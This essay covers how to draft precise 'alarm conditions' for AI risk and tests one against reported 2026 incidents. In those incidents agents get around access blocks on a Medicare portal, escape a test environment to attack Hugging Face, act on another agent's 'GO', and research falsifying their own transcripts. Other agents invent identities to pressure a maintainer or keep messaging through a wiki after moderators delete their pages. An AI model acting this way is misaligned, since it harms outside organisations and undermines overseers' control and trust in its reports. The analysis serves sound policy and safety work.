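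Even with a notice period, the developer has to carry out the pause itself. An author can assign smaller consequences to others, such as having a foundation release a deposit or an evaluator publish a warning. A compulsory pause would probably need a law. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

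### Avoiding the test

People may also object that publishing a trigger tells a developer which test to avoid. An alarm condition can remove the incentive to skip the test by treating an untested model as having failed. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing, and failure means a pause that costs $100 million. Running the test has an expected cost of $20 million. Skipping it costs nothing without this rule but $100 million with it, so under the rule the developer does better by running the test.

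Anthropic's policy moved in this direction in 2024. The company had to make a positive case that its models were far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. This presumption of danger helps explain why it introduced safeguards when the biological evidence was unclear. But Anthropic found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

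A developer could also run the test badly, for example by giving the model too little time. Outside evaluators should run it on a schedule, though not too often. Anthropic lengthened one of its intervals between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequency. The evaluators should publish what the test measures but keep the problems secret, so that the developer can't train a model on them or stop just short of a failing answer.

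Some changes in behaviour are welcome. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Publishing a trigger is most likely to lead to better safeguards when building them is easier than avoiding or disputing the test.

### Watching the wrong event

A precise condition can also draw attention away from dangers it doesn't mention. GJ Open gives this as a reason for keeping some questions broad, and the problem may be worse for alarms, because people can take an unmet condition as reassurance. Anthropic's list of dangers has changed since 2023. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily, and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who watched only for the dangers on the old list would have missed the risk of sabotage.

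"If this happens, we should be alarmed" doesn't imply "if this doesn't happen, we shouldn't be". Readers will often infer the second anyway, so the author should say in the text that it doesn't follow. The author can also add a broad clause for unforeseen events, such as "any incident that two of the three panel members consider at least as serious". Because this clause is so loose, it should trigger only an inquiry, while the precise condition can trigger the stronger response.

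### Rewarding harmful acts

Metaculus discourages questions that could reward harmful or illegal acts. It asks writers to imagine stakes high enough that someone would interfere in real events to change the outcome. If that interference would be inherently harmful or illegal, the question is usually unsuitable, although volunteer moderators can allow it when the public interest is clear. Metaculus also bars questions about the deaths of particular people. Someone interested in a judge's health, for example, should ask when the judge will leave the court.

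Nobody is paid when an alarm condition is met, but someone can still benefit from the response. If a cyberattack by one company's AI agent would halt that company's work, a rival could gain by provoking the attack. A campaigner who sincerely wanted a pause might also be tempted to provoke it. The worry that someone will cause the event therefore applies to alarm conditions too, especially when the response affects only one developer.

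Excluding attacks that somebody provoked would lead to arguments about who instructed the agent and why. A better trigger, where possible, is one that people can bring about without hurting anyone. For example, "An agent breaks into a hospital's network" gives troublemakers a reason to attack a hospital, whereas they could meet the condition "An evaluator shows that an agent can break into a copy of a hospital's network" by doing safety research. The second trigger also comes earlier, though it is weaker evidence of how agents behave outside a test. Where only real harm would be convincing, the author may have to accept some risk of provocation, as Metaculus does when it makes an exception.

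### Posting the condition as a live question

An author could get some of the missing protections by posting the condition on a forecasting platform. Moderators would review the draft, and forecasters would have a reason to look for gaps because their scores would depend on the wording. The author also couldn't quietly edit the platform's copy. If somebody had copied one of Anthropic's old thresholds into a question, the question could have stayed open after February 2026 and recorded whether a model reached the threshold, but it couldn't have restored the pause.

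The forecasts might give an early warning. If the probability rose from 5% to 40% in a month, a developer could prepare before the event. But the probability would also depend on whether somebody was likely to run the test, publish the result and persuade the resolver, so it could fall because a company had become more secretive.

Metaculus might reject the condition if checking it would take too long, and its rule against letting authors or other members resolve questions could exclude the author's own panel. The author could instead ask, "Will the panel publish a ruling before 1 January 2028 that the condition has been met?" An administrator could check that in minutes. But forecasters would then be predicting the panel's ruling, so they would have less reason to examine the facts themselves after the panel made a mistake.

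A question could also close without a verdict, leaving it unclear whether the alarm condition was met. On a site where people bet money, voters with a stake in the outcome could help decide the verdict, and bettors could have a new motive to cause the event. A site that awards only points seems safer for this purpose, even if it attracts fewer people.

No platform can make the developer carry out its promise, but forecasters can estimate how likely it is to do so. The author could post a conditional question: "If the panel rules that the condition has been met, will the developer pause within 30 days?" If forecasters put the chance at 30%, readers can see that they don't expect the developer to keep its word. A developer that disagreed could place a larger deposit or give an outside body a veto over changes, and see whether the estimate rose.

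## An alarm condition drafted and tested on the AI incidents of 2026

Suppose an author had published this sentence at the start of 2026: "I would be alarmed if an AI agent broke into an outside organisation's systems without being told to." Over the year, AI agents did several things that fit the sentence or nearly fit it, and people could dispute almost every word of it. This is true even though it looks harder to dispute than a sentence about an AI having its own goals, since a break-in has a victim and usually leaves traces.

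### The incidents and how people could read them

The Medicare case comes closest to the ordinary meaning of the sentence, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks and found a way around them, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

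The plain condition doesn't require any damage, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the entry "unauthorised" even while describing its impact as relatively minor. Someone could still argue that the incident shouldn't count because "broke into" suggests something worse. Researchers use the portal for aggregate statistics, the agent saw health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

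In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

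The best argument against counting this incident is that the agents had been told to hack. OpenAI's (2026) first account, on 21 July, said the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The agents were trying to pass it, and Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have considered the work cheating. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) included agents' reasoning that makes this harder to believe. One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope". OpenAI now described the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

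OpenAI's account also shows a gap in the phrase "told to", which, read literally, includes being told by another agent. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models were asked to break into a fictional target and told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet available. A model that follows such instructions has arguably done what it was told. Anthropic calls this closer to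 an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test and not in what the models were trying to do.

The three models behaved differently, however, and the plain condition can't distinguish between their cases. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In all four runs, it recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

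Press headlines don't help either. Chan (2026) reported the same incidents under the headline *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, but Anthropic says the models reached the internet by an open path and never deliberately tried to escape.

An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in one of Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language news report from bzh.life, may describe one of them. It says, without naming a source, that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' systems during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April.

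In late July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents acting against real people during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and the other was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

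AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them which uses were allowed. It found no resulting harm, and its most serious cases were failed attempts, so they don't seem to meet a condition that requires a break-in. But AISI had authorised attacks only on simulated networks, and in several cases only an alert human kept the attempt from succeeding.

In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks through software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks took place in simulations, so no organisation was broken into. Some readers will still think that waiting for a real victim defeats the purpose of an alarm.

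Developers' own test results wouldn't settle that argument. OpenAI says in its documentation for Astra that the model stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the same documentation describes outside tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks and created fake identities.

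In the mildest case, OpenAI's agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). AI agents made more than 15,000 edits, but anyone can edit the wiki, so there was no obvious break-in. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

Disclosure often came long after the event. An author checking on 30 June would not have known about the April break-ins by Claude models or the Medicare break-in. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August but didn't email the Australian agency until 10 September, about twelve weeks after the break-in. The government announced it on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. Reports also give different dates for the break-in, which took place at around 4 or 5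 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in Coordinated Universal Time.

### The redrafted condition

Suppose the author runs a firm that uses AI agents, so she can carry out the response without a developer's cooperation. Her full text might read:

- Headline: An AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's computers, and nobody chose that target.
- Purpose: To detect AI agents that get past other people's security when no responsible person meant them to. The panel uses this sentence only to choose between reasonable readings.
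- Agent: Software in which an AI model decides what to do and a program carries it out. Unreleased models, models under test and models without their usual safeguards count.
- Outside organisation: Any company, public body or other group, including an open-source project, that neither made the model nor took part in running the agent.
- Break-in: The agent reads, copies or changes something on a real system that the organisation owns or hosts, or runs code there, by getting past a technical limit on what it can see or do. Weak limits count. So does using a password or key that someone left in public, or tricking a person or program into letting the agent in. Failed attempts and breaches of a site's terms of use do not count. Nor does code that the owner runs in isolation to study it.
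- Chosen target: A person chose the target if whoever set or supervised the agent's task meant it to enter that real system. A general instruction to hack, a fictional name that matches a real one, and an order from another AI agent are not choices. It makes no difference if the agent believed the system was simulated.
- Knowing break-in: The agent carried on after its records show that it had identified the system as real, even if it later decided otherwise.
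- Period: The break-in happens between 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2027 and 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2028. Anyone may submit a documented claim until 31 December 2030, whenever the facts became public.
- Evidence: A developer's admission is enough to show a break-in. Its denials and excuses need support from the records of the run. The affected organisation and outside investigators may also supply evidence. If the developer publishes nothing within 60 days of a claim, the panel proceeds without it. Where accounts conflict, the records prevail over any summary. News reports and incident databases can start a claim but not settle it.
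- Examples that count: An agent enters a real company's server during a badly configured test. An agent doing research reads a public body's hidden files and takes nothing valuable.
- Examples that do not count: An agent attacks a simulated company. A criminal sends an agent into a named bank. An agent writes on a page that anyone can edit. Neither list is complete.
- Panel: [Three named people], who have agreed in writing and take no money from AI developers, decide by majority and publish reasons within 120 days of a claim. [A published list] supplies replacements. If the panel misses the deadline, the next three people on the list have 30 days. Anyone may appeal once, within 30 days, to [a second named panel], which has 60 days and may correct only a misreading of the text or overlooked evidence.
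- No verdict: Allowed only if the records are gone for reasons outside the developer's control and no other source shows what happened.
- Default: If the developer holds records and does not give them to an outside investigator within 60 days of a request, the panel decides against it every point they could have settled. If it hands over everything and doubt remains, the verdict is "not shown", which counts as not met. New evidence reopens a case unless the party offering it already had it.
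- Amendments: Each carries a date and a reason, and applies only to later break-ins. The panel also judges every case by the original text.
- Response: After any break-in, I will publish the verdict and ask the developer to explain the cause. After a knowing break-in, I will also give that developer's agents no work involving internet access until an outside evaluator reports that the cause is fixed, and for at least 90 days. An unmet condition does not mean that agents are safe.

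The text leaves out the agent's motive, because accounts of motives change. OpenAI first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

It is also hard to establish whether an agent recognised a system as real, so that question affects only the stronger response. The agents that attacked Hugging Face researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained small falsifications. The panel should therefore check transcripts against other logs where it can.

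The evidence clause lets an outside investigator see the records because a developer may control what an independent review covers. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and this is partly why the panel has 120 days.

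The affected organisation may not speak freely either. A Services Australia official wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement". OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry, has a summary labelled as AI-generated. The entry can help someone find the case, but the panel shouldn't rely on it for the facts.

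### The cases against the clauses

The verdicts below apply the condition as if its period had covered 2026. No report suggests that a person chose the real target in any of these cases, so the table omits that clause.

| Case | Real outside system entered? | Evidence | Break-in? | Knowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Yes | OpenAI's admission; Australian government | Yes | Unclear without the agent's reasoning |
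| Hugging Face | Yes | Both companies; outside investigators | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | Anthropic's admission | Yes | Yes |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test | Yes | Anthropic's admission | Yes | Disputed |
| Anthropic's internal model | Yes | Anthropic's admission | Yes | No, if the records show that it stopped |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Yes | OpenAI's admission | Yes | No, if the records show a mistake |
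| Gemini | Reported | One unsourced news report | Claim needs documents | Unknown |
| AISI's 19 actions | One doubtful action | AISI and OpenAI | Probably not | Not applicable |
| Astra in simulation | No | AISI | No | Not applicable |
| German wiki | Only pages open to anyone | Outside researchers | No, unless an agent got past a block | Not applicable |

The redraft settles the argument about agents that had been told to hack, and it no longer allows a badly configured test as an excuse. It clearly excludes the Astra simulations. An author who would be alarmed by those needs a second condition, because including them in this one would make its headline false.

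### The disputes that remain

The doubtful AISI action shows how a clause written for one case can give the wrong result in another. The draft counts the use of an exposed key because agents used exposed credentials against Hugging Face. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub key that another lab's agent had left in public. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an outside organisation, and a literal reader could call this a break-in. But the account seems to have been left over from another agent in the same evaluation, so nobody else's security was at stake. The purpose sentence therefore favours "no", but only if the panel accepts that the wording is ambiguous.

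It is unclear whether Mythos 5 identified the systems as real. It first reasoned that publishing the software would be an attack if this was the real internet, which isn't quite the same as concluding that it was. But Anthropic also says that the model "correctly intuited" that it was on the open internet before reasoning its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. A panel would have to read the transcript, and careful readers might still disagree. The verdict would affect only the stronger response, since the malicious software ran on real systems whatever the model thought.

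In the Medicare case, the missing fact is whether the agent knew the site was real. It was doing research on the live internet, which suggests that it did, but an agent can suspect that any task is a test. OpenAI holds the records, and under the default it would have 60 days to show them to an investigator. If it didn't, the panel would find that the agent broke in knowingly.

The verdict on the wiki case depends on what the moderators did. Under the draft, blocking an account counts as a technical limit, but deleting a page doesn't, because anyone can still write another. If the agents' workaround got past an account block, the verdict would change, even though their behaviour would look much the same to most people.

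People could also accept a verdict and still reject the alarm. Someone who thinks the Medicare incident was trivial can agree that it was a break-in and object that 90 days without OpenAI's agents is too much. The author can't answer that objection with better drafting.

### What hindsight did to the draft

This condition was written after the cases were known, so its success with them is almost no evidence that it would handle new ones. The draft includes two details that few people would have thought of in January 2026. It mentions fictional names that match real ones because that happened at least twice that year, and orders from other agents because one agent posted "GO".

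If the author had drafted the condition on 31 July, knowing only about Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations, it would probably have done worse. All of those incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so she might reasonably have defined the event as "an agent in a security test attacks a system outside the test". That definition would have excluded the Medicare case, although it had already happened and is the clearest example of an agent that nobody told to hack.

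A fairer test would use cases that the author hasn't seen. She could ask one group of people to invent twenty incidents and another group to judge them using only the text of the condition. If the judges disagreed about six of the twenty, she would know which clauses to repair. However, people tend to invent incidents that resemble ones they have read about.

Hindsight also affects what a "yes" would mean in 2027. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. At a rate of only one break-in per 100 million runs, a billion runs would still produce about ten. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Some of these incidents may not have been break-ins, but a new condition that needs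 only one break-in could easily be met within weeks. It might be met because companies were running more agents, not because agents had become more dangerous.

The author could keep the definitions and require a knowing break-in outside any security test. That would exclude the Hugging Face case, which many people found the most alarming of the year. She could instead require a certain number of break-ins per million runs, but only developers know how many runs there are. The draft deals with this by keeping the response to an ordinary break-in small.

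### A case the draft did not foresee

In a hypothetical case set in March 2028, an importer asks an agent to find the cheapest way to ship furniture. The agent works out that a port's unpublished schedule would help. It finds a port employee on a freelance site and pays him $200 for a copy. He logs in with his own password, knowing that this breaks the port's rules, and sends the file. The agent never connects to the port's computers. A start-up built the agent using a model from a large AI developer.

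Most clauses are easy to apply. The port is an outside organisation with a real system, the date falls within the period, and the importer asked only for cheap shipping. The definition of a break-in is harder to apply. On one reading, the employee copied the file and was allowed to log in, so the agent didn't get past anything. On the other, the agent copied the file through him and so got past the password that should have kept it out. The text covers tricking a person but not paying one, and a lawyer for the start-up would argue that it therefore excludes bribery.

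The panel would turn to the purpose sentence, which favours the second reading because the agent got past the port's security and neither the importer nor the start-up meant it to. If the agent's records show that it knew the port was real, it broke in knowingly. One member might dissent, arguing that an AI paying a man to steal a file isn't what anyone understands by breaking into a computer. An appeal would probably fail, because choosing the less natural of two reasonable readings is not a misreading. The author could then add bribery to the definition, for later cases only.

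But suppose the start-up routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days, and the employee denies everything. The port's own records show only that he logged in. The default doesn't apply, because it penalises a developer for withholding records, and the AI developer never had any. The records are gone for reasons outside its control, so the panel may give no verdict.

In nearly all the 2026 cases, an AI developer or its testing partner was running the agent, and the draft relies on this remaining true. Replacing "developer" in these clauses with "anyone who made or ran the agent" would also cover agents run by others. But a small firm could then trigger the alarm by deleting old files, so the author would have to decide how long she expects such a firm to keep them.
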